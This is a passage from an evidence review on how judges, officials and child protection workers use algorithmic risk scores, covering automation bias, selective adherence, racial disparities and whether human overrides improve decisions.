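This is the weight *w* from the formal models, measured from behaviour, and it averaged 0.61. The score had the same influence for Black and White defendants when it was lower than participants' unaided estimates, but when it was higher, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for White defendants. Participants therefore moved further toward a higher score when the defendant was Black, which is selective adherence. They also went above the score in 30% of their estimates for Black defendants and 22% of those for White defendants.

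The effect on the estimates themselves was modest. When the score was higher, seeing it raised the average estimate by 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for White defendants, a difference that was not statistically significant in one of the paper's two tests. Part of the pattern also came from double-counting previous arrests. Participants went above the score for defendants with many arrests, although the score already accounted for them, and Black defendants had more arrests on average. Once the researchers controlled for such facts, race no longer predicted whether participants went above or below the score, but it still predicted how much a higher score influenced them.

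When participants saw the score, their false positive rate was 18.3% for Black defendants and 9.0% for White ones. For both races, the score had moved participants about 39% of the way from their unaided rate to the algorithm's lower rate, so it helped both groups despite the bias in how people used it. A court that behaved like these participants would produce fewer false positives for both races if it introduced the score, and fewer still if it applied the score automatically instead of letting reviewers alter it.

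Green and Chen found racial bias again in a larger experiment the following year, but other results are less clear. *Do I Look Like a Criminal? (2020)*, a study of how people judge defendants, notes that Dressel and Farid, using the same recruitment website, found no effect of race on predictions of reoffending. However, Dressel and Farid were comparing human accuracy with an algorithm's, while the bias Green and Chen found was in how people responded to a score. An experiment by Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi left little room for people to follow a score selectively, because participants did not significantly change their decisions in response to an algorithm, even when they had an incentive to be right or learned how accurate it was.

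*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with civil servants. Participants played members of a school board who had to let one of three teachers go. They saw a written evaluation of each teacher and a score from 1 to 10 predicting the teacher's future performance. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst evaluation. The researchers randomly told participants that the score came from either an algorithm or human experts, and told everyone that it was 95% accurate.

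Members of the public followed the algorithm about as often as they followed the experts, which is evidence against special deference to algorithms. Among 605 participants in the first experiment, 11.5% followed the algorithm and 11.9% the experts. Among 904 in the second, the figures were 10.8% and 9.5%, a difference well within chance. Most people went with the written evaluation instead. The results do not show whether the roughly one in ten who followed the score were right to do so, given its advertised accuracy.

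The second and third experiments also varied the surname of the teacher with the lowest score. It was either typically Dutch or El Amrani, which is common among people of Moroccan descent. This table shows how many participants of Dutch descent dismissed that teacher:

| Participants | Source of the score | Dutch surname | Moroccan surname |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public (792) | Algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
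| Public (792) | Human experts | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Civil servants (1,203) | Algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Civil servants (1,203) | Human experts | 10.7% | 7.1% |

When the algorithm's and the experts' scores are taken together, members of the public dismissed 12.3% of the low-scoring teachers with a Moroccan surname and 8.6% of those with a Dutch one. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc treat this as selective adherence. The support is weak, because the difference is statistically significant only if one assumes its direction in advance. It also comes almost entirely from the experts' score, while with the algorithm it was one percentage point. The researchers could not establish that the source of the score mattered, but their experiment provides little evidence that people follow algorithms in particular in a prejudiced way.

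The civil servants, by contrast, were less likely to dismiss the low-scoring teacher if she had a Moroccan surname. They were also less likely to follow the score if it came from an algorithm (4.8% against 8.6% in the full sample of 1,345). They took part in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government resigned over a scandal in which the tax authority, partly with the help of an algorithm, wrongly accused many families of foreign descent of benefits fraud.

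Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think this timing is the most likely explanation for the difference. A third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a public algorithm. Among those who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the reluctance to follow the algorithm was smaller and could have been due to chance. But the civil servants may also have wanted to look unprejudiced, since the survey panel had links to the government. Professional training could also explain the difference, but the researchers doubt it because other studies have found discrimination among trained officials. The experiment cannot separate these explanations or show how long any effect of the scandal lasted.

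All these participants were using the tool for the first time. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc warn that officials could become more deferential after years with a system that usually seems right, which may be why research on pilots and doctors has found more automation bias. Officials also do more than predict outcomes. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites a later experiment in which Green and Chen found that a risk score can change how heavily people weigh risk against other considerations. A judge who sees a score might therefore detain more people even if the score makes the judge's predictions more accurate.

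### Arbitrary scores and disagreement between reviewers

None of the experiments described so far measured whether reviewers agree with one another. Sele and Chugunova measured accuracy. Gaudeul and colleagues measured gaps between groups, as did Alon-Barkat and Busuioc. Green and Chen measured both. About 14 people judged each defendant under each condition in Green and Chen's experiment, so they could have checked how much answers about the same defendant varied, but their paper concentrates on averages and racial gaps.

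Indirect evidence suggests that a recommendation does not make reviewers uniform. Of 156 participants who told Green and Chen how they had used the score, about half started from it and adjusted, 37% formed their own view first, 6% simply followed it and 6% ignored it. People who would otherwise have agreed can disagree if they give the score different weights. In the Joint Research Centre's study, the professionals' personal preferences affected their choices as strongly with a system as without one. That effect should have shrunk if reviewers blended their own view with the system's at a fixed weight.

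Lee and colleagues examined another source of inconsistency, the choice of model. Two models can be equally accurate overall and still score the same person differently, so a decision about that person could depend on which model an agency uses. The researchers worked with a highly selective US university during its 2021–22 admissions round. They built two models from past admissions decisions, one using a single year of data and the other using two. Beside each application, officers saw a score from 1 to 10 from one of the two models, chosen at random.

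The models performed similarly but gave different scores to 73% of the 19,545 applicants. If the score influenced officers, applicants who happened to be shown with the higher of their two scores should have been admitted more often. Their admission rate was 0.42 percentage points higher, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. The effect did not grow consistently with the gap between the two scores, and it was also small for women, ethnic minorities and applicants whose parents had not been to university.

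This experiment is better evidence than a survey because experienced staff were making real decisions. But its result is only partly reassuring, because the data rule out only effects larger than about one percentage point. Since only about 4% of the applicants with differing scores got in, a lucky score could have raised an applicant's chance of getting in by as much as a quarter without the experiment detecting it.

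The reason the effect was so small is also unclear. Officers may have paid little attention to the scores, or they may have relied on them but disregarded small differences. The university presented the score as a rough guide to where to direct attention, not as a recommendation to admit or reject, and officers also had essays and references. The flag in DWP's advances model, by contrast, determines whether a member of staff looks at a request at all, so an arbitrary difference between two models would change who gets reviewed, however independent-minded the staff are. The admissions experiment also did not compare officers with one another, and two officers could disagree about every application even if the score influenced neither of them.

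### Changing the review

In many systems the official sees the recommendation first and only has to confirm or change it. One such system is RisCanvi, which predicts reoffending by prisoners in Catalonia and has one button for each choice. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, a study that simulated RisCanvi, reports that officials using RisCanvi agree with the algorithm 96.8% of the time. The researchers suspect that the design encourages this, because officials never have to state a judgment of their own and the algorithm's assessment may anchor their decision. An alternative is to ask for the official's judgment first.

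Green and Chen tried this and other changes in their second experiment, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019). They asked 1,156 people to assess defendants and 732 to assess loan applicants, with 40 cases each. Some participants saw no score and some saw a plain score. The rest used one of four modified versions:

- The form already contained the score as the answer, which participants could change.
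- Participants gave their own estimate, then saw the score and answered again.
- The score came with an explanation of which facts had raised or lowered it.
- After each answer, participants learned what the person had actually done.

Making a judgment before seeing the score gave the best results for both defendants and loans. Every version with a score reliably beat having no score, except the one with feedback, which did no better for defendants. People who got feedback may have read too much into single outcomes. Even when a 20% risk score is accurate, about one in five defendants with that score will break the rules.

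Green and Chen found that, in every format, people showed racial bias in how they used the score and did not rely on it more when it was more accurate. Judging before seeing the score therefore seems to reduce errors, but it can't be relied on to make people treat groups equally. It might also preserve more of the differences between officials, if people who have committed to an answer are reluctant to move towards the score. DWP goes further by withholding the score altogether, but its staff can still treat similar files differently.

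Explanations have also fallen short of researchers' hopes. Green and Chen hoped theirs would stop people from counting the same facts twice, but people still did. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study could see how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade, including the marks women lost for being women, but they followed the discriminatory system as often as the fair one. Everyone who had a system also had these explanations, so the study cannot show whether people would have behaved worse without them.

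Training officials on a tool's known errors is promising in theory, but the evidence so far does not confirm that it works. *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* (Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci, 2024), an overview of research for the British public sector, reports early signs from simulated trials that warning judges about a risk tool's low accuracy may reduce automation bias. If a general warning led reviewers to clear more wrong flags, but by the same share in every group, the ratio between groups' remaining wrong flags would not change. To reduce that disparity, officials would need to know which groups the tool wrongly flags more often.

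The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed wanted clearer guidance on when to override a system, and complained that they never learned whether decisions had turned out well. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the study, recommends such guidance and suggests giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. Such data would show patterns across hundreds of decisions, which are much more informative than the single-case outcomes Green and Chen used as feedback. But the Joint Research Centre's experiment did not test either remedy.

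According to Zerilli and colleagues, people also seem less inclined to accept an algorithm's output uncritically if they are accountable for the decision. Designs that force users to pay attention can reduce overreliance too, although users tend to like them less. How accountability affects fairness probably depends on what officials are held accountable for. The Dutch civil servants had just seen a government fall because of false accusations, and they were unusually lenient towards the teacher with a Moroccan surname. An official whose managers ask only about missed fraud, by contrast, has a reason to uphold every flag.

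## Judges with risk scores and advisory guidelines

Courts provide the strongest causal evidence on officials who work with recommendations. Judges' decisions have real consequences, and many courts assign cases by rota, so chance often determines which judge a defendant gets. Over time, the judges in one courthouse see similar defendants, so if one judge jails far more people than another, the difference probably comes from the judge. Laws that introduce or weaken a recommendation also take effect on a known date, sometimes for only some defendants, which gives researchers a comparison group. Courts also record who misses a hearing or gets arrested again, so researchers can check many release decisions against what happened next. They cannot check decisions to jail someone this way, because a person in jail has no chance to do either.

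Judges in the same court can differ a great deal. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. Bail is the set of conditions for release before trial, which in the United States often include paying money. After setting aside a minority of cases that fitted no simple rule, the researchers could reproduce most of each magistrate's decisions with a few questions about age and criminal record, but the rules differed between magistrates. In similar cases matched by the researchers, the same magistrate reached the same result 76% of the time, and different magistrates only about 55% of the time. The magistrates refused release without payment in 82.5% of all cases, so two cases picked at random would usually have had the same result. The matched cases were therefore probably not typical, and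 the difference between the two percentages is more informative than either one.

### Sentencing guidelines that stopped binding judges

The US federal sentencing guidelines are a simple algorithm in which a table converts the seriousness of the offence and the defendant's criminal record into a recommended range of months in prison. Judges had to stay within that range in most cases until January 2005, when the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in *United States v. Booker*.

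The economist and legal scholar Crystal Yang linked almost 400,000 federal defendants to the judges who sentenced them. In *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (2014), she found that sentencing differences between judges doubled once the guidelines became advisory. Judges appointed after that change strayed further from the guidelines than those who had worked under the mandatory system, which suggests that some of the earlier appointees followed the guidelines out of habit. Some of the increase came from prosecutors, who seemed to choose charges with mandatory minimum sentences partly according to which judge had the case.

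The evidence that judges' discretion made sentencing more racially unequal is weaker than the evidence that it made sentencing less consistent. In *Free at Last?* (2015), Yang found that the gap between Black and white defendants' sentences grew by almost two months after the ruling, or about 4% of the average sentence. Sonja Starr and Marit Rehavi had found no evidence of any increase in *Mandatory Sentencing and Racial Disparity* (2013). They objected that most studies compare defendants with the same recommended range, which depends on what prosecutors charge and which facts they put forward. This hides any bias at those stages, so Starr and Rehavi followed cases from arrest onwards. They also looked for a sudden change around the date of the ruling, to separate its effect from longer trends. This made them less likely to mistake another change for an effect of *Booker*, but they could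 have missed an effect that built up slowly as new judges replaced old ones.

Advisory guidelines influence judges even when the calculations are wrong. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, cites work by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, who used arithmetic errors in guideline calculations as a natural experiment and found that mistakenly high or low recommendations affected the sentences judges imposed.

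### A recommendation that added no information

Albright's study separates the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the prediction behind it. In Kentucky, a court officer interviewed each arrested person, added up points for 12 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person had missed court before, and telephoned a judge, who set bail within minutes. The officer could tell the judge whether the risk was low, moderate or high. From 8 June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone with a low or moderate score (below 14 out of 24), which covered 90% of cases. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as brief as "flight risk".

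Albright compared cases below and above the cut-off, before and after the law, using about 131,000 decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. The rate of release without money bail started at about 31% for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, and rose by 15 percentage points more for them than for high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation.

Part of that increase may be an effect of the score, because the law also obliged judges to consider it. Albright estimates that judges were already considering it in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other 20%, she concludes that the recommendation alone increased release without money bail by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points for defendants near the cut-off. About 16% of defendants just above the cut-off were released this way, so this is a relative increase of 30–40%. The range does not account for sampling error. But Albright also found an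 increase of about 15 percentage points among people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges would have recognised them as low-risk without any score.

So a recommendation can change decisions without giving the official any new information. Albright's explanation is that it protects judges from blame. If a released defendant commits a serious crime, the judge can point out that the legislature recommended release. Her results fit this explanation, but she did not observe judges' motives directly.

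The law had much less effect on who got out of jail. The American Constitution Society (2018) reported that the release rate for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants rose from 63% to 67%, but would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendation. Some of the people who no longer had to pay would presumably have found the money anyway.

### Prejudiced judges or different courts

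*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2024), an earlier version of Albright's paper, also compared the law's effects by race. The recommendation increased release without money bail by 17.5 points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Albright's estimate of the difference from all the cases together is 8 points (95% confidence interval roughly 1 to 15). The main text of the 2025 version omits this analysis, which is a reason to treat the result with some caution.

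The earlier version makes it possible to compare judges before the law, the recommendation alone, and the two together:

| | Black defendants' shortfall in release without money bail |
|---|---|
| Judges before the law | 1.4 points |
| If judges had always followed the recommendation | 3.3 points |
| Judges with the recommendation | 9.3 points |

Always following the recommendation would have produced a racial gap because fewer Black defendants had scores below 14, but judges' overrides made the actual gap nearly three times as large. If judges had used a fixed weighted average of their own view and the recommendation, the gap would have been between 1.4 and 3.3 points.

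One possible reason is selective adherence, in which individual judges treat the same score differently depending on the defendant's race. The Intercept (2020) described a 2019 study that found Kentucky judges were more likely to override a moderate score and set cash bail if the defendant was Black. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson told the magazine that judges took "moderate" to mean low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black ones.

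Albright's analysis suggests that most of the difference arose because judges with many Black defendants followed the recommendation less often in general. In more than half of Kentucky's counties, fewer than 5% of defendants are Black, while in a few more than 30% are. When Albright allowed each judge to respond to the law in their own way, the racial difference in its effect shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. A judge whose share of Black defendants was 10 percentage points higher than a colleague's responded about 4 points less to the law. Stevenson's own earlier study of the reform found the same pattern.

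A Kentucky judge could therefore treat every defendant alike and still contribute to a statewide racial gap. Teaching judges to ignore race would do little to close this gap, and getting reluctant courts to follow the recommendation as often as the others would do more. The reason for their reluctance is unclear. Judges there may have expected more criticism for releasing people, but the relationship is no longer statistically significant once Albright accounts for whether a county is rural. The analysis also does not rule out prejudice. The remaining racial difference among defendants seen by the same judge, about 2 points, is too small to distinguish from chance, but prejudice could also explain why courts with many Black defendants are stricter with everyone.

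### Sentencing in Virginia and a trial in Wisconsin

Bail judges are supposed to consider only what a defendant might do before trial. Sentencing judges can also consider what the person deserves, so they may reject a risk score without disputing the prediction. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), by Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac, compares felony sentences before and after Virginia courts adopted the risk tool that Ge and colleagues used for their simulation. Defendants with high scores got longer sentences and those with low scores got shorter ones, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

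Judges were especially lenient towards young defendants, although the young are more likely to reoffend. Many judges consider young people less blameworthy. A judge who gives a 19-year-old a shorter sentence than the score suggests may therefore be pursuing a lawful aim that the tool leaves out.

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores, reports Stevenson and Doleac's finding that judges' departures from the recommendation led to longer sentences for Black defendants. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think this may reflect bias against an out-group. Judges may also have responded to facts that are missing from the data and differ between the groups, so the pattern is evidence of a disparity but doesn't prove what caused it.

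Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendation to divert low-risk offenders from prison. Fewer people would have gone to prison, sentences would have been shorter, and reoffending would have risen slightly. The simulation assumes that the people judges imprisoned would, if released, have reoffended as often as released people with the same score. If judges noticed signs of danger that the score missed, the true increase in reoffending would be larger.

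A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, avoids some of these problems. Researchers randomly varied whether judges saw the Public Safety Assessment, a score that adds up points for nine facts about a defendant. The judge could release the defendant on a signature or require a small or large cash bail. Kosuke Imai, Eli Ben-Michael and their colleagues analysed 1,891 cases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges who saw the recommendation followed it 70% of the time, but that seeing it made no significant difference to how often they were too harsh or too lenient, judged by later reoffending. The researchers found no significant effect for men or women, or by race.

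This is the cleanest design, but it cannot rule out modest effects. If the cases were split evenly between the two arms and about 30% of defendants had the outcome in question, a trial of this size would often miss a difference of less than about 6 percentage points. Within a racial group, it would often miss even larger differences. The 70% figure is also weak evidence of the score's influence, because judges who had not seen the recommendation may have agreed with it nearly as often.

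Ben-Michael and colleagues then compared the score alone with judges alone. Applying the score automatically would have led to more errors overall and more unnecessary cash bail than the judges' own decisions. In Green and Chen's experiment, by contrast, lay people would have done better by copying the score.

### Comparing overrides with the score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) gives the most detailed evidence on whether judges' overrides improve decisions. It covers 37,855 bail cases decided by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. Each judge saw a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6, a recommendation to release or detain, and some facts the algorithm did not use, such as whether the defendant was homeless. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% of all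 recommendations. Because the algorithm recommended release far more often than detention, harsh overrides (3,784) outnumbered lenient ones (3,142).

Simply comparing judges with the algorithm's recommendations would be unfair to lenient judges. Someone who releases more people will usually release more who go on to miss court or get arrested, even if they rank defendants by risk perfectly. The researchers therefore asked what would have happened if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants as each judge:

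effect of discretion = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate.

Misconduct here means missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ends. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 14 of those 80 (17.5%) commit misconduct. If the judge had released the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores instead, and 12 of them (15%) would have committed misconduct, then the judge's discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.5 percentage points.

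Some of those 80 low-scoring defendants are in jail, so nobody knows what they would have done if released. But some judges release almost everyone whose score is below a given level. Cases are assigned almost at random, which gives every judge a similar mix of people, so the outcomes of those judges' defendants are a good guide to the whole group. The researchers drew a line through the results of all the judges and extended it to the point where a judge would release everyone.

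Discretion increased the misconduct rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.5. The researchers estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. The journal version by Angelova and colleagues keeps the 90% estimate, which is fairly robust. It stays between about 74% and 98% under other methods, definitions of misconduct and groups of defendants. The estimate that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing people at random is much less robust. It falls to 41% if the researchers do not adjust for when cases were heard, and to 20% if only missed court dates count as misconduct.

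Judges seem to have detained many of the wrong people. Among the 83% of defendants who were released, 15.9% missed court or were arrested. The researchers estimate that the rate would have been 14.7% if judges had released everybody. Those figures imply that only about 9% of the people who stayed in jail would have missed court or been arrested if released, although the estimate is uncertain enough that the true figure could be 20%. If the estimate is roughly right, judges could have released everybody without raising the misconduct rate among released defendants. The number of missed hearings and arrests would still have risen, because more people would have been free.

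About two thirds of judges also had a wider gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct than the algorithm would have had. A third had a narrower one. The judges who were more accurate than the algorithm tended to have narrower gaps too, so accuracy and racial equality did not conflict in this court.

### What the better judges did differently

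The researchers divided the judges into a stronger and a weaker group, according to how likely each was to have done worse than the algorithm. The division doesn't seem to be due to luck, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half. The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, for defendants with similar scores and criminal records. Experience, sex, race and political party did not predict which group a judge was in. Former police officers were less likely to be in the stronger group, but with only 62 judges this could be due to chance.

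Stronger and weaker judges seem to have differed mainly in how they used facts that the algorithm ignored. Weaker judges were about 9 percentage points less likely to release a defendant with an out-of-state address than a comparable defendant without one, while stronger judges were about 3 points less likely. An out-of-state address did not predict misconduct particularly well. Stronger judges paid more attention to violent charges and warnings from court staff, which were better predictors.

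This supports the best argument for human review, that officials know things the algorithm doesn't. The Harris County study also supports it. Manchanda and colleagues examined a sample of decisions that no simple rule could explain, and traced every one to an error in the records, a charge outside the county, or a detail of the case that the database lacked. But extra information helped only some of the judges in the mid-Atlantic city. Angelova and colleagues built a model that predicted the weaker judges' decisions from the facts the algorithm used. Following this model, and so applying their own usual habits consistently, would have produced less misconduct than these judges' actual decisions.

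The stronger judges may have changed defendants' behavior, in addition to predicting it better. They were about 9 percentage points more likely to require treatment for drug or alcohol problems and 13 points more likely to require supervision. If those conditions prevented some arrests, part of the judges' advantage came from setting them, which an algorithm that only recommends release or detention cannot do.

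Prejudice probably played some part as well. Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, the weaker ones reported giving more weight to a defendant's race. Judges also released fewer defendants after hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, even though that case gave them almost no information about the next defendants. Over the following four shifts, their release rate was 5.4 percentage points lower. The drop was 10 points for non-white defendants and less than 1 point for white defendants. Weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 points and stronger judges' did not change, though the difference between the two groups was not quite statistically significant. Release rates were back to normal by the fourth shift.

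A defendant's chance of release therefore depended on what the judge had heard that week, and almost all the harm from this inconsistency fell on one group. Angelova and colleagues think judges overreacted to a vivid case. Albright suggests they may instead have feared blame, since a shocking crime makes any release look riskier for the judge. The right remedy depends on the explanation, because better training would not help a judge who already knows the defendant is low-risk but worries about press coverage.

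Aims other than prediction are a less plausible explanation here than in Virginia, because the law told these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Angelova and colleagues also tested whether the weaker judges were focusing on preventing serious crimes rather than missed hearings. When the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

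These judges usually made up their minds from the report before the hearing, which took place by video and lasted less than five minutes. They rarely asked the defendant anything. The result might therefore not apply to a caseworker who has time to investigate.

### How large the effects are

Judges depart from recommendations often, though the rate depends on what the recommendation is:

| Court | Recommendation | Departures |
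|---|---|---|
| Mid-Atlantic city | Release | 12% |
| Mid-Atlantic city | Detain | 54% |
| Dane County | Signature release or cash bail | 30% |
| Kentucky after the 2011 law | No money bail | Roughly half |

The Kentucky figure is an approximation from Albright's results. The override rates don't measure the quality of judges' decisions. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges who improved on the algorithm overrode it about as often as judges who did worse.

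Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. They cite a meta-analysis of 22 studies by Viljoen and colleagues, which found that the odds of imprisonment were 37% lower with risk assessment. If that effect were real, a court that used to imprison 40% of defendants would imprison about 30%. But Viljoen and colleagues judged more than half of the studies to be at serious risk of bias, and the Wisconsin trial, which had a much stronger design, found no comparable effect. Lawson and colleagues separately reviewed 21 articles and found little evidence that the tools affect racial groups differently. They also reported a shortage of good studies.

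Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also see no sign that judges rely too much on scores, which they think should ease concern about automation bias. They point out that the tool's influence in Virginia declined over time. This is good evidence against the idea that judges gradually stop thinking for themselves. It is weaker evidence about the recommendations judges accept, because a judge who overrides half of them could still accept, without scrutiny, some that the file shows to be wrong. And in Kentucky, judges changed their decisions in response to a recommendation that gave them no new information about the obviously low-risk defendants.

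High-quality studies cover only a few tools, nearly all in the United States. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise field results on imprisonment, reoffending, errors and race, but these results do not show whether a score makes different judges' decisions more alike. The sentencing guidelines probably did make decisions more alike while they were binding, given how much judges' decisions diverged once the guidelines stopped being binding. Kentucky's recommendation was advisory from the start, and some courts followed it much more readily than others.

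## Child protection workers who depart from the score

The most encouraging evidence on human review comes from child protection hotlines in the United States. When someone reports that a child may be abused or neglected, officials must decide quickly, often from incomplete information, whether to investigate. An investigation is intrusive and can traumatize a family that has done nothing wrong, but failing to investigate can leave a child in danger. A group can therefore be harmed by too many investigations or too few.

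### How the Allegheny tool scores a call

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. The first version combined two models. One predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate, and the other predicted whether the child would be in foster care within two years if it did. Both used county records about the people named in the call, such as earlier child protection cases, criminal records, mental health treatment and welfare benefits. The tool's score summarises these records but not the caller's account, which staff assess themselves.

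Each model gives each child a score from 1 to 20, but staff see only the highest score on the call. If one child scores 1 and 15 on the two models and a sibling scores 10 and 3, staff see 15, which counts as high risk. According to *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022), a caseworker gathers information and makes a recommendation before running the tool, then passes the report to a supervisor, who sees the score and makes the final decision. If any child scores 18 or more on the foster care model, the county labels the case a "mandatory" investigation. Only a supervisor can override this, and must document the reasons. Supervisors did so for 21% of the children with this label.

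By law, some allegations of abuse go straight to investigation, so the tool matters only for other calls. In late 2018 the county dropped the model that predicted new reports. Its human services department explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) that a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse. Cheng and colleagues watched a caseworker handle one such case, in which a divorced couple had reported each other three times and the county had substantiated none of the reports.

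### The racial gap with and without workers

Cheng and colleagues compared what workers did between August 2016 and May 2018 with what the algorithm would have done alone. The algorithm would have investigated 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. Workers using the tool investigated 62% and 53%, a gap of 9 points. The county then told the researchers that their data contained errors and sent a better set. The same team's re-run, *Extended Analysis* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022), found lower rates but a similar pattern:

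| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Algorithm alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

The county has never let the algorithm decide alone, so the researchers simulated this by assuming that the county would investigate every child who scored 15 or more and no others. They chose 15 partly because it would have led to about as many investigations as the workers ordered. The match is worse in the corrected data, where the rule would have selected about 59% of these children for investigation and workers selected 47%. The size of the algorithm's gap also depends on the cut-off, and 15 gave one of the largest gaps. But the finding that the algorithm's gap is larger than the workers' is solid. In the original data, it held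 at every cut-off from 10 to 20. In the corrected data, even a rule that selected only the "mandatory" cases would have produced a gap of 11.7 points.

If workers had given the score a fixed weight of 0.3 and their own judgment 0.7, their gap would have risen from 7.8 points (the first row of the table) to about 10.8. It barely changed. Workers therefore seem to have stopped the algorithm from widening the gap, but there is little sign that the tool helped them narrow their own. The comparison over time is weak evidence either way, because the county introduced the tool everywhere at once and the mix of calls may have changed.

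A smaller gap also does not show that the workers' decisions were more accurate. An office that tossed a coin for each call would have no racial gap but would protect children badly. If children in one group are in danger more often, equal rates of investigation would leave more of them at risk. To try to measure accuracy, the researchers counted an investigation as correct if the child entered foster care within two years or someone reported the child again within two months. In the original data the algorithm was right more often than the workers (51.0% against 46.5%), but in the corrected data it was right less often (48.4% against 50.4%). The measure is also circular, because only the county can place a child in foster care and it is more likely to do so after investigating. Stapleton and colleagues now think the data support no clear conclusion about which was more accurate.

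In the original data, workers removed children of both races from the algorithm's list for investigation and added others. For every 100 Black children, they removed about 22 and added 13; for every 100 white children, they removed just under 18 and added more than 19. To find out why, Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed 13 staff in 2021. Many thought the score was too high for families who had a lot of contact with public services, and too low for those who could afford private ones. One family had a score of 20, but the child was already in custody, so the caseworker saw no point in an investigation. Five caseworkers also said they allowed for racial bias in who gets reported. These accounts are plausible, but staff gave them at least three years after the decisions in the data, and after the researchers had shown them the racial figures.

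### When the tool displayed the wrong score

For more than a year after its launch, the tool sometimes displayed the wrong score because database queries returned zeros for facts that were on record, such as whether someone had a particular history with the county. The displayed score was usually correct or close to it, but some errors were large enough to put a case on the wrong side of the threshold for a "mandatory" investigation.

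De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Workers followed the recommendation less often when the displayed score was wrong than when it was right, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval. They could look up the records that the tool had processed incorrectly, so they could notice when a family's history did not fit its score.

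This is evidence against strong automation bias, since workers who copied the score would have followed right and wrong scores equally often. It is less clear that workers were detecting errors, because those who ignored the screen and judged every case from the file, which contained the true history, would also have agreed less with wrong scores. However, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that decisions changed noticeably once the tool was in use, so the score had some influence. Workers could also have rejected many wrong scores and still accepted others that the file contradicted. The researchers found no significant change in racial or socio-economic disparities after the county introduced the tool, which fits the corrected figures above.

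### A randomised trial in Colorado

The Allegheny studies cannot show whether the tool made children safer, because no comparable group of families went without it. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial in a large Colorado county that had such a group. For each household, a computer randomly determined whether staff could see a score from a similar tool. The trial covered 4,681 children and ran from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five people discussed each report and had to agree on a decision. The score predicted whether a child would be removed from home within two years. It was based mostly on the family's history and did not use the new allegation. Staff did not have to look at the score, but their notes show that they did in at least 73% of cases.

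Grimon and Mills then checked hospital records across the state. Children whose team could see the score had 21% fewer injury admissions, about 13 per 100 children compared with about 17. If the tool had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time (p = 0.068). An index that combined injuries with five other possible signs of maltreatment was also lower, by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The researchers had named the six outcomes in advance but not the index, and counting the relevant visits instead gives a slightly weaker result (p = 0.10). All six outcomes were better when teams could see the score, so the tool probably helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

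The results on group disparity are weaker. Gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income shrank by 50% to 80%, but none of these reductions was statistically significant. An earlier draft reported a highly significant combined result, but this was due to a software error. Without the score, teams investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children. With it, they investigated both at similar rates. That would be an important correction of human bias if it held up, but only 170 of the children were Black, and some of the groups compared had as few as 23 children.

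### Better decisions without following the score

When teams in the trial could see the score, they chose differently among children with similar scores. They did not investigate high-scoring children more often, and they ordered about the same number of investigations overall. With the tool, the children they chose not to investigate had fewer signs of harm in their later hospital records. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%.

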